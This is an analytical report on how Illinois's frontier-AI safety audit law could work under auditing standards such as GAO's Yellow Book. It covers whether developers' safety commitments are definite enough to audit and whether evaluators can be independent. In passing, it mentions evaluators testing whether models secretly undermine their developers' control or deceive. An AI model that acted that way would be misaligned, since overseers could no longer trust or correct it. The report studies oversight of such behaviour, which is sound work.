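GAO wrote the Yellow Book, or generally accepted government auditing standards (GAGAS), for auditors of public programmes. Federal inspectors general must follow it, as must auditors of many charities and local governments that receive federal money. A private AI company would be an unusual subject, but auditors can use the Yellow Book for government bodies, recipients of government awards and "other entities", whether a law requires it or they choose it. Its definition of a "program" includes processes, policies and activities, which easily covers a developer's safety process.

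The Yellow Book covers financial audits, attestation engagements, reviews of financial statements and performance audits. The type of engagement depends on the auditor's objective. For financial audits and attestation engagements, GAO incorporates the AICPA's standards and adds its own requirements. GAO wrote its own standards for performance audits because, as O'Reilly's *Fieldwork Standards for Performance Audits* notes, the AICPA's standards don't cover them.

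An auditor outside government who performs a Yellow Book examination in the United States must be a licensed accountant or work for a licensed accounting firm. The performance-audit chapters contain no such rule, so a research organisation that tests models could conduct a performance audit. It would need a formal system for managing the quality of its audits and would have to submit to review by outside auditors, both of which would be difficult for a small laboratory.

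A performance audit can cover compliance, internal control and effectiveness at once. The auditor could check whether the company ran the promised biology test, whether its procedures would have caught a missing test, and whether its safeguards achieve their purpose. GAO also allows prospective analysis, in which the auditor draws conclusions from assumptions about the future, including management's own. For example, the auditor might examine a developer's forecast that its next model will remain below a capability threshold, and report that the forecast depends on an unsupported guess about how fast the model's laboratory skills will improve.

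The effectiveness objective comes closest to the question of adequacy. According to GAO's *Performance Audit Discussion* (2021), auditors who focus on effectiveness try to establish a cause-and-effect relationship between what a programme does and whether it achieves its objectives. If nobody used a developer's model to make a weapon last year, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody competent may have tried. An auditor can't learn much from the absence of a rare catastrophe, so she would need intermediate evidence, such as how often the filters stopped skilled testers.

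GAO's Yellow Book also allows a wide range of criteria. An auditor may measure a programme against the organisation's own policies, technical standards, expert opinion or the performance of comparable organisations, so she does not have to rely only on the developer's framework. If she thought a developer's biology test was too easy, she could compare it with other developers' tests or convene a panel of virologists. The criteria must still be relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and an evenly divided panel would be unlikely to meet those requirements. The auditor needs no written assertion from the company, because she measures the programme against the criteria herself.

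GAO mentions the American Psychological Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* among the companion standards that performance auditors may use. These standards deal largely with whether a test measures what its makers claim. Psychologists developed these ideas for exams taken by people, but they also apply to AI evaluations, where a biology quiz might measure textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon.

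In place of an opinion, the performance auditor reports findings and conclusions. A fully developed finding has four parts:

- **Criteria** describe what should have happened. The framework promises a biology test on every new model before release.
- **Condition** is what did happen. The company tested a version of the model from March 2, trained it further and released the result on April 10 without another test.
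- **Cause** explains the gap. The release form had a box for "biology test complete" but no space for the version tested, so the manager who ticked it did not notice.
- **Effect** is the consequence or potential consequence. For some weeks the company did not know whether the model on sale had crossed the threshold.

The cause is the most useful part for an Illinois auditor because it links a broken promise to the defective control behind it, and the Act requires her to report on both. It also leads to a recommendation, in this case a new line on the form. The effect is harder to measure. An auditor of a road programme can count potholes, but a missed biology test changes the probability of something that has not happened. GAO lets the auditor leave out parts that her objectives don't require, so she could report the gap in testing without quantifying the danger.

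Two of GAO's reporting rules would improve on the Illinois Act. The auditor must disclose significant restrictions on her work, including denied or excessively delayed access to records or people. The Act does not expressly require a list of what the developer withheld. She should also point out matters outside the audit's scope if readers might otherwise assume she had covered them. After a pure compliance audit, she would have to warn the public that she had not judged whether the developer's promises were adequate.

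Her report also contains a standard statement that she followed the Yellow Book. If she did not meet every applicable requirement, she must modify the statement and explain why. The statement covers the auditor's conduct, not the developer's, so a report with an unmodified statement can still contain many serious findings against the developer.

In 2021 GAO adapted its methods to AI in an accountability framework for federal agencies and other organisations that use AI. The framework sets out practices, questions and audit procedures for governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor could reuse much of the governance material, but GAO had in mind agencies that deploy AI systems in their programmes, and the framework has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

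### What the Illinois phrase could mean

The most literal reading of "generally accepted auditing standards" is GAAS. Courts often assume that legislators who use a technical term intend its technical meaning, and this term has had one for decades. But the audit would be close to impossible under GAAS, so a court would probably look for a reading that makes the provision workable.

A more workable reading takes the phrase to mean the AICPA's attestation standards, which also belong to accountancy. Many people outside the profession call any work by accountants "auditing", and an attestation examination can produce the opinion on compliance that Illinois wants. California's AB 1405 already accepts work that licensed accountants do under these standards. The law firm Akerman describes the Illinois audit as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols, which an examination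 is well suited to assess.

The main objection to this reading is that it would exclude auditors the Act seems to allow, since the Act requires no accountant's licence. According to the news report *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said developers were widely expected to be able to use the four largest accounting firms. He thought developers might also use members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations. Those organisations could not sign an AICPA examination unless they worked through a licensed firm.

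The Yellow Book fits best in substance, because an auditor can conduct a performance audit covering both compliance and controls without an accountant's licence. Its full name also differs from the Illinois phrase by only one word, "government". But the omission of that word is evidence against reading the phrase as a reference to the Yellow Book, since the Illinois legislators could have required it clearly, as Congress did in statutes such as the Inspector General Act.

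On the broadest reading, the phrase covers any recognised standards suited to the subject, including ISAE 3000 and perhaps ISO's rules for certifiers. The Act supports this reading because it names no issuing body, adds "and best practices", and allows auditors from outside accountancy. Cooley, another law firm, repeats the phrase without tying it to any particular set of standards. The drawback is that a developer could look for the most lenient standard and an auditor willing to apply it. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reported a related complaint from the trade group Chamber of Progress, which called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards".

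The broad reading is the most plausible because it is the only one that fits easily with the rest of the Act. An auditor who relies on it still runs a risk, since the Attorney General may favour a narrower one. An accounting firm can reduce that risk by conducting an examination under the Yellow Book, which incorporates the AICPA's attestation standards and so satisfies two of the narrower readings. A research organisation doesn't have that option and would do better to conduct a performance audit.

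The choice also depends on how much the audit should cover. Cooley expects AI audits to involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", which goes well beyond Akerman's check on stated protocols and would favour a performance audit even if the auditor is an accounting firm. The auditor should name her chosen standard in the engagement contract before work starts and again in the public report. The Act already requires her to disclose how she did the audit, and naming the standard lets readers look up what she was supposed to do.

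## Are safety commitments definite enough to audit against?

An auditor needs criteria under any standard, and in Illinois most of them will come from the developer's own safety framework. Some commitments in these frameworks are easy to check, such as publishing a report every few months. Others are so vague that the developer could hardly break them, or depend on a conclusion that only the developer can reach.

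### What makes a criterion suitable

The AICPA's attestation standards require criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A developer's promise to test every new model for biological-weapons uplift is relevant to a reader who worries about engineered diseases. It is objective if the developer hasn't picked a test that its models are bound to pass. It is measurable if competent auditors looking at the same facts would reach roughly the same answer, even if that answer isn't a number. The criteria are complete if, together, they omit nothing that would change a reader's decision. A framework that covered only public releases would be incomplete if the developer used its riskiest models only internally.

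Readers must also be able to see the criteria. If only some readers can, AICPA rules require the accountant to restrict the report to them. That would be awkward in Illinois, where the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Under the PCAOB's archived standard on internal control, the company also had to evaluate its own controls against suitable criteria before an accountant could examine them.

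An auditor's response to unsuitable criteria depends on when she notices them. Under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, an auditor who notices before accepting the job must ask for changes and, if she doesn't get them, decline unless the law requires her to accept. The Illinois Act requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't require any auditor to accept, so in principle every firm could turn down a developer whose framework is too vague to audit. An auditor who notices after starting must consider withdrawing, and if she stays, she can't give a clean opinion. She can also limit the audit to the promises that are definite enough, as long as she tells readers which ones she left out. Most frameworks mix definite promises with vague ones, so Illinois auditors will probably do this.

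### Reading real commitments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes the commitment "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is the company's public assessment of the dangers from its models. This commitment easily passes the test of measurability because the auditor only has to compare publication dates. The duty to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees also passes easily.

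But the easiest promises to check may not be the ones that matter most. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It also admitted that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin that its policy required. An auditor could have proved the delay in minutes, but it was the least important of these lapses. Although the safety margin was stated as a number, the promise was not measurable, because the company had no technique for estimating the margin with confidence.

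At the other extreme, some promises are impossible to break. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. The company would comply even if it consulted nobody, so an auditor's report of compliance would be true but misleading. The paper also quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 statement that it expects its security measures "to evolve substantially", which is a forecast that an auditor cannot test for compliance.

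*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that vague commitments of this kind "cannot be meaningfully audited", which is true of purely optional clauses. Its example was the phrase about soliciting expert input, which Anthropic had by then dropped from its policy. The company now promises that it "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties". This is easier to audit but still difficult, because an auditor who sees two or three Risk Reports a year can't tell much about what is usual. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with a condition and a consequence. For example, a developer could promise to consult two outside virologists whenever a model scores above a stated level on its biology test.

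Promises that depend on the developer's judgement are harder to classify. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable "if we [Anthropic] conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automating AI research. An auditor can check who reached the conclusion, when, and on what evidence. But if Anthropic concluded that the model fell short and commissioned no review, the auditor can't report a breach merely because she would have decided differently.

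Events in November 2026 show how much can depend on that conclusion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". Yet in a document dated the day before the announcement, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

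Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's expected progress. However, an auditor still has to decide whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. That duty applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not named one, so on a literal reading the duty might not apply yet. But the policy counts progress that the company only expects, so another auditor could decide that the announcement was enough to trigger the duty. If two competent auditors can reach opposite answers from the same documents, the criterion isn't measurable.

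Even a goal with a deadline can be open to interpretation. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. By January 1, 2027, the method was to match the combined "current" abilities of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives October 6, 2026 as the completion date. To verify this, an auditor would have to decide whether one collection of weaknesses was more substantial than another. The auditor would also have to decide whether "current" meant February or the period from April to September, when Anthropic ran the bounties used for the comparison. Missing the goal would also not have broken the policy, because Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals and "not hard commitments".

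### Turning promises into checks

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer assess whether a developer follows its own framework. Before the review, the developer or a firm it hires could break each promise down into controls that either exist or don't. In the paper's invented example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. Five controls support this objective, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective.

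Checking a promise through specific controls makes the answers more consistent, but the controls can stop serving the promise's purpose. A developer could hold every required meeting and still have a safety case that is wrong. Whoever chooses the controls also decides how demanding the review will be.

The paper describes two alternatives. The reviewer can grade the promises as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation, or rate each process on a five-level maturity scale. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level 1 means little or no forecasting. Level 3, which companies often aim for, means the company consistently follows a fully described process and uses the forecasts in its decisions. The scale suits promises about regular habits, but applying it is expensive, and few reviewers use it to judge compliance.

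Any of these reviews would take time from managers, lawyers and technical staff, on top of the reviewer's fees. Some costs are the same however small the review, so smaller developers may not be able to afford one. A reviewer could leak what she learns about the company's security. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a record showing that the company knew of a danger could be used against it in court. Homewood and colleagues think developers can reduce these problems with measures such as an internal rehearsal, restricted document rooms and anonymous interviews.

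The claim that reviews improve compliance is based mostly on research into audits in other fields, not on a trial at an AI developer. The proposed reviews were also designed to be voluntary. In Illinois, where a published finding could lead to a fine, employees and lawyers would have stronger reasons to be guarded. Anthropic has adopted a version of the idea and promises a third-party review of its "main procedural commitments" on "approximately an annual basis". The words "main" and "approximately" give the company some discretion over what is reviewed and when.

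### When the developer changes the criteria

Auditors already use criteria that the company under audit has partly written. Linford & Co's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* describes reports in which the auditor tests whether a service company's controls achieved the objectives in the company's own description of its system. Customers can read those objectives and switch providers if the objectives are too weak. People who would die in an epidemic caused by a misused model have no such choice, so an AI developer faces less pressure to write demanding criteria.

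The developer can also rewrite the criteria. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. The company must publish each new version by the date it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Six versions were in force at some point between January and July 2026. In that period Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes since the previous report, which an auditor could use to trace some of these revisions.

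Some revisions make a commitment both easier to audit and less demanding. Until July, Anthropic had to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It changed the requirement to a minimum of 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. After it missed its three-month limit for evaluations by three days, it extended the limit to six months, arguing, plausibly, that rushing tests makes them worse. But a developer that relaxed each rule soon after breaking it could receive a long series of favourable audit reports.

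The most important change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

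The table compares what an auditor might report on the same facts under the two policies, using version 3.4 for the later one.

| What happened | Under the May 2025 policy | Under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a threshold, adequate safeguards are late, and Anthropic releases it while rivals sell similar models | A material deviation, unless Anthropic had formally changed the requirement first | No breach of a duty to pause; the auditor checks that Anthropic published its reasoning and that the right people approved it |
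| The same, but the model is highly capable and Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close | A material deviation | A material deviation if Anthropic had no strong argument that it had contained the risk |
| Anthropic publishes no Risk Report for eight months | No deviation, because the duty did not exist | A deviation |

The new policy therefore has more duties with set dates, which an auditor can check, but it no longer has the unconditional promise that would have mattered most in an emergency. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI was more sympathetic. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, though it feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

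A developer may also do more than its policy requires. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Eadicicco reported that Anthropic's chief executive announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. An auditor could confirm the pause from release records, but before counting it as compliance, she would have to establish whether the company's promise to delay applied or the pause was voluntary.

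An auditor can make it hard to miss that a developer has weakened its framework, though she can't prevent the change. Financial auditors sometimes add a paragraph to a favourable opinion to highlight something readers need to know. An auditor of version 3.0 could have used one to explain that during the year the company had removed its promise to pause, and that her opinion on the later months did not cover that promise.

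### Full compliance with a weak framework

Suppose a lax developer promises to give its models one short biology quiz a year, and does so. An ambitious developer promises a demanding laboratory test for each of its twelve models, but misses one. The lax developer gets a clean opinion and the ambitious one may not, even though it knows far more about the dangers of its models. Illinois can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a good reason to prefer easy commitments like the quiz.

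The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights acknowledges that the Illinois audit covers compliance but not adequacy. It sees this as an advantage for now because experts still dispute the benchmarks for safety. That is a reasonable argument for starting with compliance, though the Center wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for frameworks.

Anthropic assigns the two questions to different reviews, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Its yearly third-party review covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". The outside reviewers of its Risk Reports judge the strength of the reasoning and say where they disagree. METR found its doubt about the research threshold by reviewing the reasoning, and would not have found it by checking whether Anthropic published the report on time.

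### Can outside criteria fill the gap?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a developer against applicable regulations and industry best practices as well as its own policies. Three documents are obvious candidates for the outside criteria, but none sets a maximum level of catastrophic risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable, but requires it to set criteria for acceptable risk and to justify leaving out any of the standard's suggested controls. An auditor could report that a developer had no such criteria or had ignored them. But if the developer had followed the process properly and decided to tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year, the auditor would have no basis in the standard for objecting to that number.

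The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is looser still. It is voluntary and organises good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. The framework advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, but leaves them to decide what counts as unacceptable. An auditor could use it to look for gaps, such as a failure to assign anyone to act on the results of risk measurements. It would not help her decide whether a biology threshold was too high.

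The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a usable criterion. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why the tiers are appropriate. They must also allow a safety margin, and they may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under their own rules. An auditor could therefore report that a developer had no measurable tier for biological weapons, or that it had released a model after finding the risk unacceptable. But the developer chooses where each tier begins, so an auditor could object that a tier was set too high only by showing that the developer's explanation was unconvincing.

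## Can the auditor be independent?

An auditor who calls a developer's explanation unconvincing may lose the developer as a client, and perhaps lose access to its models. Auditing standards therefore require auditors to be independent. Most of the likely candidates in Illinois have ties to the developers. Large accounting and consulting firms use or sell the developers' products, and specialist evaluators need the developers' permission to test unreleased models.

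### Seven threats

GAO requires an auditor to be unbiased and also to appear independent to a reasonable outsider. If her husband runs sales at the developer, she may judge its biology tests fairly and still fail the second requirement. Readers can't tell whether she was fair, so they have to rely on what they know about her ties to the developer.

Under the Yellow Book, the auditor first identifies any threats to her independence and judges how serious they are, separately and together. She then applies safeguards, such as taking an employee who owns shares in the developer off the team. If no safeguard reduces the threat to an acceptable level, she must decline the audit or withdraw from it. GAO makes an exception for government auditors who are legally required to do the work, but they must disclose the threat. A private auditor in Illinois couldn't use that exception, because she is free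 to turn the job down.

GAO lists seven kinds of threat:

- A self-interest threat arises when the auditor stands to gain or lose from the result. For example, an evaluator might still hold stock options from an old job at the developer, and a bad report just before the company lists its shares could cost her more than a year's salary.
- In a self-review threat, the auditor has to judge her own organisation's earlier work. A consulting firm might set up the system in which a developer records its release approvals, then audit whether that system catches missing tests.
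- Bias comes from the auditor's convictions. Someone who has campaigned to halt AI development may read an ambiguous test result as a sign of danger, and someone who thinks catastrophic risk is a fantasy may dismiss the same result.
- Familiarity comes from close or long relationships. The lead auditor might have spent four years on the developer's safety team and still have dinner every week with the manager whose decisions she is reviewing.
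- Undue influence is pressure from outside the audit organisation, including interference with the scope of the work or the choice of people to do it. A developer might let an evaluator test its next model only if it liked the last report.
- Management participation means making decisions that belong to the company. If an evaluator votes in the meeting that approves a model's release, she can't credibly audit the approval.
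- A structural threat comes from the auditor's place within government. A public testing office would face one if it belonged to a department whose main job was to promote the country's AI companies.

### What accountants must refuse

GAO leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement, but the rules for accountants include outright bans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed in the United States, forbids an accounting firm and the members of its audit team to own even one share in a company whose accounts they audit. It forbids fees that depend on the result. It also forbids direct business relationships with the client, except buying its products as an ordinary customer. A firm could buy chatbot subscriptions from the client at the usual price but couldn't go into business with the client to sell them.

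The SEC also bars auditors from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems, running its internal audit or acting as its management. The AICPA's code of conduct, which governs accountants' work more widely, is less strict about consulting. An accountant may advise a company she also examines if its managers make the decisions and take responsibility for the results.

These SEC rules cover audits of financial accounts, so they wouldn't directly govern a safety audit. A firm whose alliance with a developer barred it from auditing the developer's accounts might still be allowed to audit the developer's safeguards against biological weapons. The firm that does audit the accounts has already had to avoid such ties and may be the large accounting firm with the fewest commercial reasons to please the developer, though it would earn a second fee from the same client if it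 also audited safety.

### Accounting and consulting firms

Several of the largest firms have announced deals with AI developers. In May 2024, PwC announced that it would be OpenAI's first reseller and largest customer for ChatGPT Enterprise. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its people. In December 2025, Accenture, a consulting firm, announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 staff on Claude. The terms may have changed since, so anyone relying on an audit by one of these firms would want to see the current ones.

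The deals don't all create the same threat. Deloitte's looks mostly like a very large purchase, which the SEC's exception for ordinary customers might cover. But a firm that has rebuilt its work around Claude would find it awkward to report that Anthropic had released Claude without adequate safeguards. PwC's deal is harder to defend because a reseller earns more when OpenAI sells more. The AICPA's code treats a distribution arrangement as a threat to independence if it is material to the firm or the client. PwC has revenue of more than $50 billion a year, so it could argue that its income from reselling ChatGPT is immaterial, though that might not reassure an outsider.

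As Anthropic's auditor, PwC would have no stake in Anthropic's sales, but it would be judging a competitor of its business partner, and a harsh report could help the products PwC resells. There are only a few large audit firms and a few large developers, so alliances like this could quickly leave no pairing without a conflict of interest.

Anthropic has already given a reviewing role to one of its commercial partners, Accenture. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and assessing whether models would behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come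 from pooled or government sources. For now, Accenture has both a fee and a wider business relationship to protect.

### Specialist evaluators

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It accepts no funding from companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. It told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR relies on donations from funders including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long been concerned about AI risk. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

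METR's policy removes the audit fee as a source of pressure, but METR still relies on the developers for access to their models and free use of them for testing. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She didn't name them or give an example of a softened finding, so her account shows that evaluators feel the pressure but not how often they give in to it. The pressure is probably worst for a small organisation whose whole reputation depends on testing the newest models.

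The evaluators' staff also have personal ties to AI developers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* noted that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR also employs other people who came from the companies it evaluates. Their experience helps them understand the systems and processes they examine. But former employees of AI developers often have shares or options, which may be hard to sell while the company is private. A ban on financial interests would keep these people off the audit until they sold their holdings. Friendships are harder to deal with, and the usual safeguard is to put someone else in charge of the parts that an auditor's friends worked on.

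Critics have also questioned whether METR is biased. El Destape reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, had publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Others might worry that an organisation founded to study catastrophic risk will tend to find it. Neither worry is enough to disqualify METR under GAO's rules, which concern whether an auditor's convictions stop her from being objective. In its review of Anthropic, METR agreed with the company about the overall risk but not about the research threshold, which is some evidence that its convictions don't stop it from being objective.

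For-profit evaluators can have a larger financial stake. Goodfire, a research company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its safety work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the owners of any evaluator that a developer might buy have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, because the sale price could be far larger than any audit fee.

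Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditor independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to observe a cooling-off period before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could win business from mandatory audits, but these proposals would restrict their own organisations too.

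### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal models and the people who build them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

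| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Terms that affect independence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models secretly undermine their developers' control | OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
| METR | Looks for harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
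| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Takes no payment; OpenAI approves its staff and can refuse requests for access |
| Goodfire | Studies the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. It can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems before the work starts, and can later ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full findings. The public could therefore read a favourable report on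 a released model while a serious problem with an internal one stayed confidential.

Some of these controls are reasonable, because a developer has to protect its model weights and an outsider who can read its most sensitive files is a security risk. But GAO's rules list interference with the auditor's choice of staff as an example of undue influence, and a developer could use a security check to reject a difficult reviewer. One safeguard would be to allow rejections only on stated security grounds and have someone outside management review each one. Transluce can already take disputes over access to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management.

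The limits on conversations with employees are more worrying. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her manager told her to skip a test. If she is the only witness and OpenAI declines to confirm her story, Apollo can't publish what she said. It can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

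Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examined. OpenAI answered that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access was not "employee-like", and promised to publish which requests OpenAI had refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

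Disclosure of this kind is valuable because it lets readers discount the findings, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to it essential. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Under auditing standards, an auditor who was denied access to important witnesses would have to qualify her opinion or disclaim one.

As thezvi noted, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, so they couldn't replace an Illinois audit. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. If its advice changes how OpenAI trains or monitors its models, Goodfire would face a self-review threat in any later audit of that training or monitoring.

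### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk to her. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its inquiry.

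OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the fired researchers had described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

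The researchers called the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and had not specified what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had notified an executive after accidentally clicking on a sensitive email.

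The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can still share something he shouldn't. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though it was narrower than METR had proposed.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make an auditor's work harder. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outside organisations. His evidence is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but their fear would be understandable if they didn't know what he and the others had done wrong. An Illinois auditor could reduce the problem by agreeing with the developer on a written list of what employees may tell her before she starts. She could also insist on interviews without managers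 present and report any refusal. Federal rules forbid directors and officers of listed companies to coerce or mislead the auditor of their accounts, but the Illinois Act has no equivalent rule for safety audits.

### What Illinois and California cover

The express rules in Illinois mainly concern money, banning financial interests and result-based fees. Shares are clearly a financial interest, but a resale agreement may not be. If "auditor" means the organisation, the ban may not cover an employee's stock options. The auditor would still have to disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest, which readers could then judge.

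| Threat | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Covers financial interests and result-based fees; doubtful for alliances, and silent on dependence for access | Depends largely on the auditor's chosen standard |
| Self-review | Disclosure of conflicts | Covered: auditors may not evaluate their own work |
| Bias | Disclosure, if it counts as a conflict | Depends largely on the auditor's chosen standard |
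| Familiarity | Disclosure, if it counts as a conflict | Depends largely on the auditor's chosen standard |
| Undue influence | Weak: a right to necessary materials, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor | Partly covered: the report must disclose material gaps in evidence or access |
| Management participation | Disclosure, if it counts as a conflict | Partly covered, where the auditor would be reviewing her own decisions |
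| Structural | Little relevance to private auditors | Little relevance to private auditors |

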